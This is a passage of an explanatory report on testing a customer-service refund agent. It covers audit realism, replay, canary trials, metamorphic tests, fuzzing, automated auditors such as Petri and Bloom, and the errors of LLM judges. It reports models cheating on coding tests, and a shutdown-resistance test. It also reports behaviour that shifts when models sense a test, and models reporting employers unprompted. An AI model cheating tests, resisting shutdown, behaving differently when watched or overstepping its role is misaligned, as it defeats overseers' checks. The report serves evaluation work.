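Counting such statements also misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) instead measures a *realism win rate*. A judge model receives one transcript from a test and one from real use, and tries to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the test, so 50% would mean the judge did no better than guessing.

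Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases. They ran 50 coding tests in which the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could pass only by cheating. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the target cheated.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario looked suspicious. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone. It reached 15.0% when the researchers only rewrote the scenario, and 19.3% when they did both. The win rate is a weaker measure here because the judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. Each comparison set also had only 25 to 30 real transcripts.

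*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests a method that uses more computation for each of the auditor's moves. The auditor drafts several versions, and a copy of the target model criticises them and picks the most realistic. A companion method runs the target inside a real coding scaffold. The drafting method raised the win rate and lowered stated awareness on all four models in the main experiment, and more computation improved results further.

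Behaviour did not change consistently when the models were less aware of being tested. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the rewritten tests put more gradual pressure on the target, which the Claude models gave in to more easily, while for GPT-5.5 the scenarios only became less harmful. If so, the scores reflect changes in the scenarios as well as in awareness, and a tester can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the failure rate. When the researchers spent similar computation on more attempts at each scenario, they found worse behaviour in less realistic tests. That comparison used the worst of several attempts, which is suitable for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are.

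The retailer has an advantage over these researchers because it owns the instructions, tools and scaffold that its agent will use. It should run them unchanged in the sandbox and replace only the systems behind the tools. It can also measure a realism win rate against its own customer conversations. The agent will still sometimes suspect a test, because a stranger's request for another customer's address looks like one even when it is real.

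### Replaying recorded cases

Recorded requests don't have the patterns that a simulator repeats. The retailer can take last month's conversations, restore the database to its state on the day of each one, and let the agent answer. The tests then include misspelt, confused and unusual requests that nobody would think to invent. Each run still costs $0.50, but someone has to remove personal data and reconstruct the old records.

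But a recording can't react to the agent. If the agent asks for an order number where the employee asked for a postcode, the customer's next message will still give the postcode. Huyut's fixed script had the same fault, since it continued as if the agent had refused. Replay therefore works best for testing the agent's first decision, or single steps with the earlier conversation supplied. A simulated customer who knows the facts of the case can take over from there, but this brings back the simulator's faults.

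Old records also miss some of the requests an agent may face. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), in discussing how to schedule agents' work, points out that a replay contains only the work that the earlier system accepted, and that a new policy can change what arrives later. Customers who gave up on the retailer's old refund form are not in its records. Others may make new kinds of request once they learn that an agent answers within seconds.

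### Shadow and limited trials

In a *shadow deployment*, the agent receives live requests while staff keep doing the work, and the software records the agent's answers without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses on clinical and research platforms. The retailer would see what customers are asking now and where the agent's decisions differ from those of its staff. Running the agent on a full week's requests would cost $5,000, not including the cost of checking the results. But customers reply to the employee, not the agent, so a shadow deployment can't show how the agent's own conversations would go.

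*PEAR* (2026) provides some evidence on whether these cheaper stages predict live results. It describes a shopping search system whose developers put proposed changes through replay, shadow traffic, a short live test and a longer one. A change moves to the next stage only if the confidence interval for its effect lies above zero. The first two stages use a model's estimate of success, and the live stages use customers' behaviour. Two changes that looked good in shadow traffic later raised orders per daily user by 2.7% and 3.3%. This is encouraging, but two successes are little evidence of how many good changes the early stages rejected, since those never reached customers.

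Only a limited live trial, often called a *canary*, shows how real customers respond to the agent. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new version for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old one if results get worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes a similar trial with automatic reversal, because a fix that does well on selected test cases may fail on unusual real ones. Neither paper shows that two days are enough.

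Two days is far too short to test for the retailer's severe failures. A tenth of its traffic over 48 hours is about 286 requests. An agent that exposed a customer's data once in 1,000 conversations would have a 75% chance of getting through the trial without doing so, though at full volume it would cost the retailer $200,000 a week. The trial itself would carry an expected loss of about $5,700. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal a severe failure, but only by putting more customers at risk. A live trial is therefore a good way to find common faults that the sandbox missed, provided the retailer decides beforehand what would make it stop the trial. The sandbox is the better place to look for severe failures, because no real customer's data can be exposed there.

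## Generating test cases

The sandbox can run as many cases as the retailer can afford, but so far it has only one, the refund request for broken headphones. A language model can write a thousand more requests in a few minutes. It is harder to decide the right outcome for each request and to notice when two hundred of them are the same test in different words.

### Past failures and written rules

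Past failures are the first source of cases. When the agent or an employee gets a refund wrong, the retailer can prepare the request as it would for a replay and keep it as a permanent case. A tester still has to write down the correct outcome, because copying the recorded one could turn an employee's favour to a customer on day thirty-one into the standard for the agent. Past incidents also include only the failures that somebody noticed, and a customer whose address went to a stranger may never find out.

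Developers can use the retailer's rules to write cases for failures that haven't happened yet. Microsoft Research's *Agent-Pex* (2026) describes a tool that automates this step. A language model reads an agent's instructions and past trajectories, lists the rules it finds, and inverts a rule to produce a test designed to make the agent break it. For example, it might turn the rule "pay only after a successful identity check" into a test in which a customer says he passed the check yesterday and is about to board a flight. Microsoft Research used the tool to evaluate more than 5,000 trajectories from τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*. It also reports, without giving figures, that the generated tests expose more rule-breaking than baseline methods.

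A tool that takes rules from instructions can only invert the rules someone wrote down, so if the instructions have no rule about store credit, the tool can't generate a test from one. A model that infers rules from trajectories may list a habit as a requirement. For example, if the agent has always sent refunds to gift cards, the model may conclude that it must. A manager should therefore compare the list with the written policy before anyone generates tests from it.

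### Changing a case but not its right outcome

*Metamorphic testing* gets more use out of each case. The tester changes the case in a way that has a known effect on the right outcome, usually none, and compares the results. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, review 93 studies of the method. They define a *metamorphic relation* as a property that must hold across several related runs if the system is correct. For two runs, it has the form

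R(x₁, x₂, f(x₁), f(x₂))

where x₁ is the source input, x₂ is the follow-up input made from it, and f(x) is the system's output. The tester chooses a source input, transforms it, runs the system on both and checks the relation. Nobody needs to know the correct output in advance, because if the two outputs break the relation, at least one of them is wrong. That makes the method useful for recorded customer requests that nobody has graded.

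For an agent, the outputs to compare are the final states, since the wording and the route may differ. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, writes the relation as a pair (φ, ψ), where φ changes the description of the task and ψ specifies how the final state should change in response. Usually ψ requires no change. Suppose the customer has three past orders, and the original headphones case ends correctly with one refund of $60. The retailer can make three follow-up cases, the third by changing a tool's behaviour instead of the description:

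| Change | Right final state | Fault that the change could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "my headphones arrived broken" becomes "headphones turned up smashed, want my money back" | One new refund of $60 | The agent copes only with standard phrasing |
| Reordered record: the lookup tool lists the oldest order first instead of the newest | One new refund of $60, against the same order | The agent refunds whichever order comes first |
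| Timeout: the payment tool pays the $60, but its reply never arrives | One new refund of $60 | The agent pays a second time |

The timeout needs the most thought. If the timeout lost only the confirmation, the agent should look up the order again before it retries. If the payment system stays down for the whole conversation, the agent can't issue a refund, so ψ is different and the agent should presumably pass the customer to a person. But the retailer's hand-over rule doesn't cover outages, so writing this test has exposed a gap in the requirements.

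An agent that refunds everybody would pass the first two tests, so the retailer also needs tests in which a change should alter the outcome, such as moving the delivery date from twelve days ago to forty days ago.

A single mismatch is weak evidence, because if an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, two runs of the same case will have different outcomes 18% of the time. The tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare their success rates, unless a run breaks an absolute rule, such as by issuing a second refund.

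Gupta applied such changes to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% with paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, with 160 runs at each level. The model is old and there were only 20 tasks, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. Gupta also injected faults and returned the errors to the agent. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and a design that reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52, but these samples are too small to show which design recovers more often.

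A change can also alter the meaning by accident. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports roughly 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and warns that a paraphrase or misspelling sometimes changes what the input means. If "arrived broken" becomes "are broken", the customer no longer says that the damage happened before delivery, and the agent may be right to ask whether it did. Somebody should read a sample of the follow-up cases before blaming the agent.

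### Fuzzing the code around the model

In *fuzzing*, the tester feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watches for failures. A language model can write the inputs or write a program that generates them. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that the second approach changes the cost, because one generated program can supply many runs. The retailer could ask a model once for a generator of odd order records, with prices of zero or deliveries on 29 February, and then test its ordinary payment code for almost nothing. If the tests also ran the real model, each record would cost $0.50. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes ToolFuzz, which combines fuzzing with model-written queries to test an agent's tools.

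Fuzzing works best when a failure is obvious, such as a crash. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) looks for bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three frameworks for building agents, where failures are much less obvious. An error message in these frameworks may come from a bug or only from a badly written test, and many bugs produce no message at all.

In LogicHunter, a language model first reads a function's source code, documentation and usage examples, and writes a working script. It then changes the script to use the function in unusual but permitted ways, and adds *probes*, which are assertions about what should be true afterwards. Ordinary software runs the tests and discards duplicate failures and those caused by the test script. An agent then investigates each remaining failure by reading documentation and source code and running experiments. The tool reports a bug only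 if four independent investigations all conclude that the failure is one.

One probe inserted the same fact twice into a LlamaIndex data store and checked that the store held one copy. It held two, without any error message. The code saved entries as one data type and searched for them as another, so it never recognised a duplicate. (A payment system with that bug would be popular with customers.)

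Long and colleagues found 40 previously unknown bugs, 32 of them silent. Developers confirmed 30 of the 40 and fixed 26. Four existing test generators reported no bugs by their own criteria. The researchers then examined 506 of the generators' failures, using LogicHunter's investigating agent and manual checks, and found one genuine bug. The older tools therefore couldn't recognise silent bugs, and their tests rarely triggered any.

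To measure false reports, two developers labelled 1,000 failures from the generated tests and judged 28 to be bugs. The investigating agent's reports were correct 91% of the time, and it flagged 0.21% of the harmless failures, but it missed 28% of the bugs. A stronger model that judged each failure without investigating was correct in 29% of its reports and flagged about 4% of the harmless failures. However, on a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed, the investigating agent found 61%, fewer than the simpler judges did. The agent's caution saves people time but lets some bugs through, which is a sensible trade-off when 97% of failures are harmless.

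### Automated auditors

A fuzzer can test the payment code, but it can't spend twenty messages trying to persuade the refund agent to reveal an address. An automated auditor such as Petri can do this. The tester writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of what to investigate, such as "find out whether the agent gives an address to a caller who claims to be the customer's husband". The auditor model plans a scenario, writes the target's instructions, and invents tools and the results they return. It then plays the caller over many turns.

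If the target refuses, the auditor can *roll back* the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. It can also *prefill* the target's reply by writing its first words. A judge model then scores each transcript for qualities such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 models, and the January 2026 version has 181.

Anthropic warns that the absolute size of the scores depends on how many seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary, so the scores are not failure rates. Rollback adds to the problem because it lets the auditor retry. If the agent reveals an address on the auditor's tenth approach, the retailer has found a real fault but still doesn't know how often customers will trigger it.

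Invented scenarios can also provoke behaviour for the wrong reason. In some of Anthropic's tests, models found evidence of apparent wrongdoing by their employer and tried to report it. They sometimes did so even when the scenario described a clearly harmless act, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that familiar story patterns influenced the models. Its researchers removed one element at a time to see which ones affected the behaviour, and the retailer can do the same with the suspicious husband.

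In its basic form, Petri has no real order database behind the invented tools, so there is no final state to check. To get one, the retailer would need to connect its own agent and sandbox. Petri's third version makes this easier by separating the auditor from the target, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that already runs the target inside three real coding scaffolds.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring how common a fault is once an auditor has found it. The tester describes one behaviour, and a model works out what it involves, writes many scenarios that might provoke it and runs them without rollback. A judge scores each run from 1 to 10, and the *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score at least 7.

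To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to show ten odd habits. The tool distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86.

The measured rate still depends on which model runs the test conversations. In the study, changing only that model while keeping the same scenarios shifted the results substantially. For one habit, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and by about 6 when other models did. An elicitation rate is therefore useful for comparing two versions of the refund agent under the same set-up, but it doesn't estimate how many of the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests will go wrong.

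Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the transfer to May 2026. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom now writes the seeds and a scoring scale for Petri, which runs the conversations and scores them.

### Turning one failure into new tests

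Suppose the refund agent hands a customer over to a person and ends the conversation without recording the reason. It may have treated the hand-over as the end of the job, or something in that case may have confused it. Rereading the trajectory won't show which explanation is right.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by building new tasks from them. A model first explains the failure by stating the mistaken or missing action, where it occurred, what triggered it and how to correct it. The tool then builds *sibling tasks* that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. For the refund agent, these might be hand-overs about a late parcel, a lost password and a wrong address. If there are at least three siblings and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the tool classes the error as a behaviour of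 the agent.

The researchers collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and scaffold. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached the sibling tests, and 94 of those had at least three siblings. Among those 94, the error recurred often enough to meet the two-thirds threshold for 20 explanations, recurred less often for 26, and never recurred for 48.

An explanation may be right even if the error doesn't recur in the siblings, because they may have lost the real trigger or the model that checks for the error may have misjudged the result. Still, a team that rewrote its agent's instructions after every plausible diagnosis would probably waste much of its effort. Testing the explanation before rewriting the refund policy would cost the retailer little. Three siblings with three runs each would cost $4.50 in sandbox runs, plus the cost of building the siblings.

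### How generated tests go wrong

In ProbeAgent's records of 1,451 rounds of building tasks, automatic checks rejected 349 candidate tests and a reviewing model rejected another 638, so at least two-thirds of the rounds failed. The most common defect, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323 rounds the grader did not evaluate the requested outcome, and in 255 it enforced a requirement that was not in the instructions. The reviewing model may have rejected some valid tests, but a retailer that keeps every generated test should expect many invalid ones.

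Redundant tests make a large collection look better than it is. In the LogicHunter comparison, the fuzzer Fuzz4All produced 26,416 failures on LangChain, but only eight remained after the researchers removed duplicates and failures caused by the tests themselves. Bloom has an explicit setting for diversity. At 0.2, fifty cases consist of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each.

A generated test can also copy the mistakes of the system it is supposed to check. Some tools run a program, record its current output and use that as the expected result. This is useful for detecting later changes, but if the program already has a bug, the wrong output becomes the expected result. The same can happen when one model both runs the refund agent and writes its tests. If the model counts the thirty days from the order instead of the delivery, the agent's decision and the expected outcome will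 be wrong in the same way, and the test will pass.

Coding agents often write tests for their own work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined whether this helps by analysing 5,000 runs on 500 software problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The test files contained more statements that printed values than assertions that checked them, so the agents seem to have used them largely to see how the code behaved.

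When the researchers changed the instructions to encourage or discourage test writing, no model's success rate changed significantly. With test writing discouraged, Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and solved 13 fewer problems. The data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi, so they don't show that the tests were useless. Chen and colleagues also point out that a test with a wrong expected result can misdirect a repair. An agent's own tests may help it work, but they are weak evidence that the work is correct. The retailer should take expected outcomes from the policy and have a person confirm them.

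### Measuring coverage

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, is easy to measure for the ordinary code, but it shows only that the code ran. In the LogicHunter comparison, a fuzzer called TitanFuzz covered 54% of the tested LangChain code, not far below LogicHunter's 62%, but found only one genuine bug across all three frameworks.

For the agent as a whole, the retailer can count rules and conditions instead. Each rule needs at least one case where it applies and one where it narrowly doesn't, such as requests on day thirty and day thirty-one. If the retailer distinguishes four reasons for a refund, three positions relative to the deadline, three results of the identity check, three ranges of amount and four states of the payment tool, there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432 combinations of conditions, and running each once would cost $216. Sixteen well-chosen cases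 are enough to cover every pair of values at least once, but they may miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions combine.

These counts describe the planned tests, and the actual runs may differ. If a customer fails the identity check twice, the agent should hand over without calling the payment tool, so a timeout planned for that tool never happens. Coverage should therefore be measured from the trajectories. The retailer's list of conditions also contains only what somebody thought of, so the retailer can sort a sample of last month's conversations by type and count how many have no matching test case.

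### Checking a case before keeping it

Huang and colleagues begin with two automatic checks:

g(π*) = 1 and g(nop) = 0

Here g is the grader, π* is a reference solution that performs the task correctly, and nop means doing nothing. The grader must pass the reference solution and fail an agent that does nothing. In the headphones case, π* can be a short script that checks identity, gets the customer's "yes" and pays $60, and nop can be a script that ends the conversation at once.

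Test cases where the agent should refuse a refund need more than a database check. When a customer asks for a refund on day forty, the agent should leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes that check. The grader must also require a reply that refuses the refund. The retailer should also run a script that refunds everyone and confirm that it fails the test.

These controls don't detect shortcuts, because neither the reference nor the idle script uses one. A reviewer who did not write the case should read the request, the policy and the grader together and look for ways an agent could pass without doing the job, such as skipping the identity check.

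A case that every agent fails is worth checking, but it isn't necessarily broken. Huang and colleagues audited nine such environments and found that the reference solution passed in all of them. At $10 per human-checked run, checking one run for each of 200 new source cases would cost the retailer $2,000. It can check a smaller sample of the variants, provided it records which source each one came from. If a source case turns out to have the wrong expected outcome, every variant that inherited that outcome must also be corrected or removed.

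## Judging whether a run passed

A well-built test case is of little use if the grader misjudges the run. Graders can be programs, LLMs or people, which differ widely in cost and tend to make different mistakes.

| Grader | Cost per run | What it can check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the final state | Almost nothing once written | Records, such as a refund's amount and account | Fails a valid result that its writer did not expect, or passes a right result reached by a forbidden route |
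| Program that reads the trajectory | Almost nothing once written | Logged events and their order | Misses whatever the log or the rule leaves out |
| LLM judge | Under a cent for a small model and a short transcript, more for longer ones | The meaning of messages, such as whether a refusal was clear | Passes failures that look like successes, or fails sound runs if its instructions are strict |
| Person | $10 | All of these, including cases that the policy leaves unclear | Overlooks details, and disagrees with colleagues about the policy |

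These costs exclude the work of writing down the expected final state for each test case. Nobody can do that in advance for live requests, which is one reason companies use LLM judges.

### Programs and LLM judges compared with people

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has a program that reads the application's own data to check whether the agent succeeded. The researchers had people grade 120 completed runs, then graded the same runs with the programs and with an LLM judge, using one checklist for both. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, while the LLM judge matched it on 95. The judge worked from the agent's actions and screenshots, where a decisive mistake can be tiny. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which a program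 that reads the cells would catch.

The programs did this well only after repairs. On 450 simple practice tasks, they disagreed with an LLM evaluator 159 times, and 76 of those disagreements came from faults in the programs. An automated process fixed 68 of those 76. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on 85.2% of the comparison set, only about six percentage points better than the judge. Wei and colleagues also left out tasks that programs could not fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins two boxes. Their comparison therefore covers the kind of work that suits programs best, which would include the refund agent's payments but not its explanations to customers.

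Programs can also be too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the checker had rejected a valid result, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker still failed it. The researchers found no wrong verdicts among the 24 runs from a benchmark whose programs check records in a business database, as the retailer's would, though that is a small sample. They did not examine passes, so their audit can't show how often the checkers accepted bad work.

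*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied agents much closer to the refund agent. Im graded 2,160 runs from an airline and a shop in four ways: a check of the final state, an LLM judge, the same judge given the company's policy, and a minimal program. The program compares only whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the runs by hand.

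In 11 of those 120 runs, the agent made a change that the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. When Im gave it full transcripts instead of shortened ones, it still passed at least 10. Both programs caught all 11. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

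The minimal program missed 25 runs in which the agent was right to make a change but got its content or timing wrong. For example, it would pass a run in which the refund agent sent back $600 for the $60 headphones.

Im's main judge was a small, old model, GPT-4.1-mini, which cost $5.10 to read all 2,160 runs twice with the policy. Without the policy, the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its instructions, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had found correct in every respect. *PROBE* (2026) also reports an overly strict judge of policy compliance, which flagged 77% of 207 cases as violations when people flagged 20%. A retailer therefore can't assume that its judge will be too lenient, or that a stronger model with more information will be more accurate.

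### Asking an LLM judge narrower questions

LLM judges do better when each question concerns one clear requirement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which contains 2,458 such questions with human answers. Of these, 1,615 are about research reports and 843 are about coding agents' trajectories, which are roughly seven times as long as the reports. A judge's score is the average of its accuracy on satisfied requirements and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones (balanced accuracy), so guessing scores 50.

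Of the 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports (94.7) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the trajectories (89.4). The human labellers averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final answers, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. However, the researchers had removed ambiguous requirements, which a real refund policy may contain. The human work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per requirement.

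These scores differ sharply from Im's, but Im asked for one verdict on a whole conversation, and the models and tasks also differed. The narrower questions may therefore explain only part of the gap. Still, the retailer can easily ask "Did the agent explain why it refused the refund?" instead of "Did this run pass?", and it should ask one question per call. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into one call, every model they tested became less accurate on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points.

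Taking the majority of three to five readings by the same judge also helped, but further readings added little, because voting removes random variation but not consistent mistakes. A panel of different judges can have the same weakness. In *GAUGE* (2026), the average of four judges picked the wrong agent in 27 of 87 close comparisons, exactly as often as the best single judge, because the four tended to make the same mistakes. The errors of the three leading models in RuVerBench overlapped much less, by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on trajectories. The retailer would have to measure how much the judges' errors overlap on its own runs before paying for a second judge.

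*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use. If the refund agent works from an outdated copy of the policy and the judge reads the same copy, both will approve the same wrong refund. The judge should have the current policy and the payment records as well as the conversation.

Programs can also overrule a judge. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simple rules to flag suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output, and sent them to a second judge from a different model family. Across 9,218 runs, this cancelled 143 positive scores that the run records did not support. The retailer can apply an even simpler rule and fail any run in which the agent announces a refund that is not in the payment log.

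People are the usual standard for all these comparisons, but their labels contain errors as well. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an expert who rechecked 30 apparent successes from a benchmark with human labels and judged eight of them to be failures. Im's two labellers agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of runs, even after they had met to settle the criterion. The retailer should have two people label some runs independently and resolve their disagreements before it measures a judge against them. (It will also need to check whether its reviewers' standards shift over time.)

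### Correcting a judged pass rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *true acceptance rate*, a, is the share of successful runs that it passes. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of failed runs that it passes. If p is the agent's true pass rate, the judge passes a share a of the successes and a share f of the failures, so the judged pass rate is

q = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the correction:

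p = (q − f) / (a − f)

Suppose the refund agent's judge has a true acceptance rate of 95% and a false acceptance rate of 20%, and passes 87.5% of runs. The true pass rate is then (87.5 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 90%. Rogan and Gladen introduced this method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with both rates estimated from a *calibration set* of runs that people have labelled.

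The estimates can be poor. If people label 200 runs for $2,000 and find 20 failures, the false acceptance rate is estimated from those 20 runs alone. If the judge accepted four of them, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 92% down to 85%. Planting faults is one way to get more failures to label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator.

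The correction is also too imprecise for an agent that rarely fails. At the retailer's target of 1% ordinary failures, this judge would reject 575 of 10,000 runs, including 495 sound ones. If the retailer estimated that the judge accepts 94% of sound runs instead of 95%, the formula would return a pass rate above 100%.

With a very lenient judge, the retailer might see no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in live transaction agents, and concludes that a judged failure rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate.

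### When the agent changes and the judge does not

Suppose the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions. The new version truly succeeds in 85% of runs, five points fewer than before. Its messages are more polished, and the judge accepts 40% of its failures instead of 20%. The judged pass rate is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 40% = 86.75%. If the retailer applies its old calibration, it gets (86.75 − 20) / 75 = 89%, so a five-point fall looks like a one-point fall. If the test cases matched live requests, the new version would make 500 more mistakes a week and cost another $20,000, but the retailer would estimate only 100 more mistakes and $4,000 from the corrected figures.

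In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li tested in September 2026 whether this happens with real agents. Li took 35 publicly released coding agents, all built on the same scaffold, and their solutions to 250 software problems. Each problem comes with tests that decide whether a solution works. Three LLM judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each problem and solution, without the test results, and decided whether the agent had solved it. Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer agent versions to compare, mostly model upgrades, which made 60 comparisons across the three judges.

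The judges often accepted failed solutions, at rates that varied widely between agents. The median false acceptance rate was about 66% for two of the judges and 40% for GPT-6 Sol, whose rate ranged from 2% for one agent to 69% for another. On the same problems, the rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the other half. The average correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed solutions was 0.82. In a later check on the same problems, Li found the same pattern among eight agents built on a different scaffold.

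The judges' estimates of the difference between two versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Li then corrected each newer version's score with error rates measured on the older version, as the retailer did above. The average error grew to 19.5 points, and the correction made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The judges separated good solutions from bad ones only weakly, with a − f typically between 0.19 and 0.38. Because the correction divides by a − f, it multiplied any change in a judge's behaviour roughly three to five times.

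Part of that growth comes from chance variation, which the correction also magnifies. In simulations of judges whose error rates did not change from agent to agent, the correction still made the average error 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges. The increase also varied by judge. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, went offline before finishing, but its error on the cases it completed grew only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

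Even without the correction, in eight of the 60 comparisons a judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the test results could not confirm. When one agent moved to a newer set-up, its success rate in the tests fell by 0.4 points, while two judges' scores showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Li also had judges compare two older customer-service agents on *τ-bench*. In the shop tasks, the database check put Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine points ahead of GPT-4o, but the judge GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. This is probably because every one of Claude's conversations broke a policy rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, and the database check doesn't test for that. The judge was wrong only if the shop doesn't care about the rule, which the shop should have decided when it wrote its requirements.

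The study has several limits. Software tests sometimes reject good solutions, so some "false" acceptances may have been correct. Another model, GPT-5.5, disputed the test result for 23% of the failed solutions that most judges had accepted. It did not dispute results more often for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend, but a planned human review had not taken place. The coding judges saw only the finished solution, and a judge that read the whole trajectory or ran the code might do better. Public releases may also differ more from one another than two drafts of a retailer's instructions. Li did not establish why stronger agents' failures are more convincing. Li tested one plausible cause, the agent's own closing message, but adding it to what the judges read made no measurable difference.

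This shows that the retailer can't tell from labels on the old version whether its judge will behave as badly.

### Random audits

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a November 2026 proposal by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, derives the error from applying an old calibration to a new agent. If the true acceptance rate stays the same, the error is the new agent's failure rate multiplied by the rise in false acceptance, divided by the old a − f. For the refund agent this is 0.15 × 0.20 / 0.75, or four percentage points, which is the gap between 85% and 89%.

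Their remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new agent's runs, with a known probability of selection for each run. The estimate of the true pass rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [mᵢ + (Rᵢ/φᵢ)(yᵢ − mᵢ)]

where n is the number of runs and mᵢ is a prediction of whether run i passed, which can simply be the judge's verdict. Rᵢ is 1 if a person checks the run and 0 otherwise, φᵢ is the probability of that check, and yᵢ is the person's verdict. On average Rᵢ/φᵢ equals 1, so the prediction cancels out and leaves the human verdict. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the judge is.

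Suppose the retailer makes 4,000 sandbox runs of the new version for $2,000, and the judge passes 3,470. People check each run with a probability of one in ten, about 400 in all, for $4,000. They would typically find 24 runs that the judge wrongly passed and 17 it wrongly failed. Each of these errors stands for ten in the full set, so the corrected number of passes is 3,470 − 240 + 170 = 3,400, or 85%.

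Some runs can have a higher probability of being checked than others. The retailer could check every run in which the judge and a program disagree and a random one in twenty of the others, as long as it weights each label by the inverse of that run's probability of being checked. It can't let reviewers choose the runs that look interesting, because then it wouldn't know the probabilities.

In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a single calibration applied to all of them was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error for each agent was below 0.3 points. They also simulated an evaluator who recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run. All of the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations, so a retailer that stops checking as soon as the result looks good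 will often be misled. Their alternative intervals all contained the true value in 99.5% of simulations, but they were wider.

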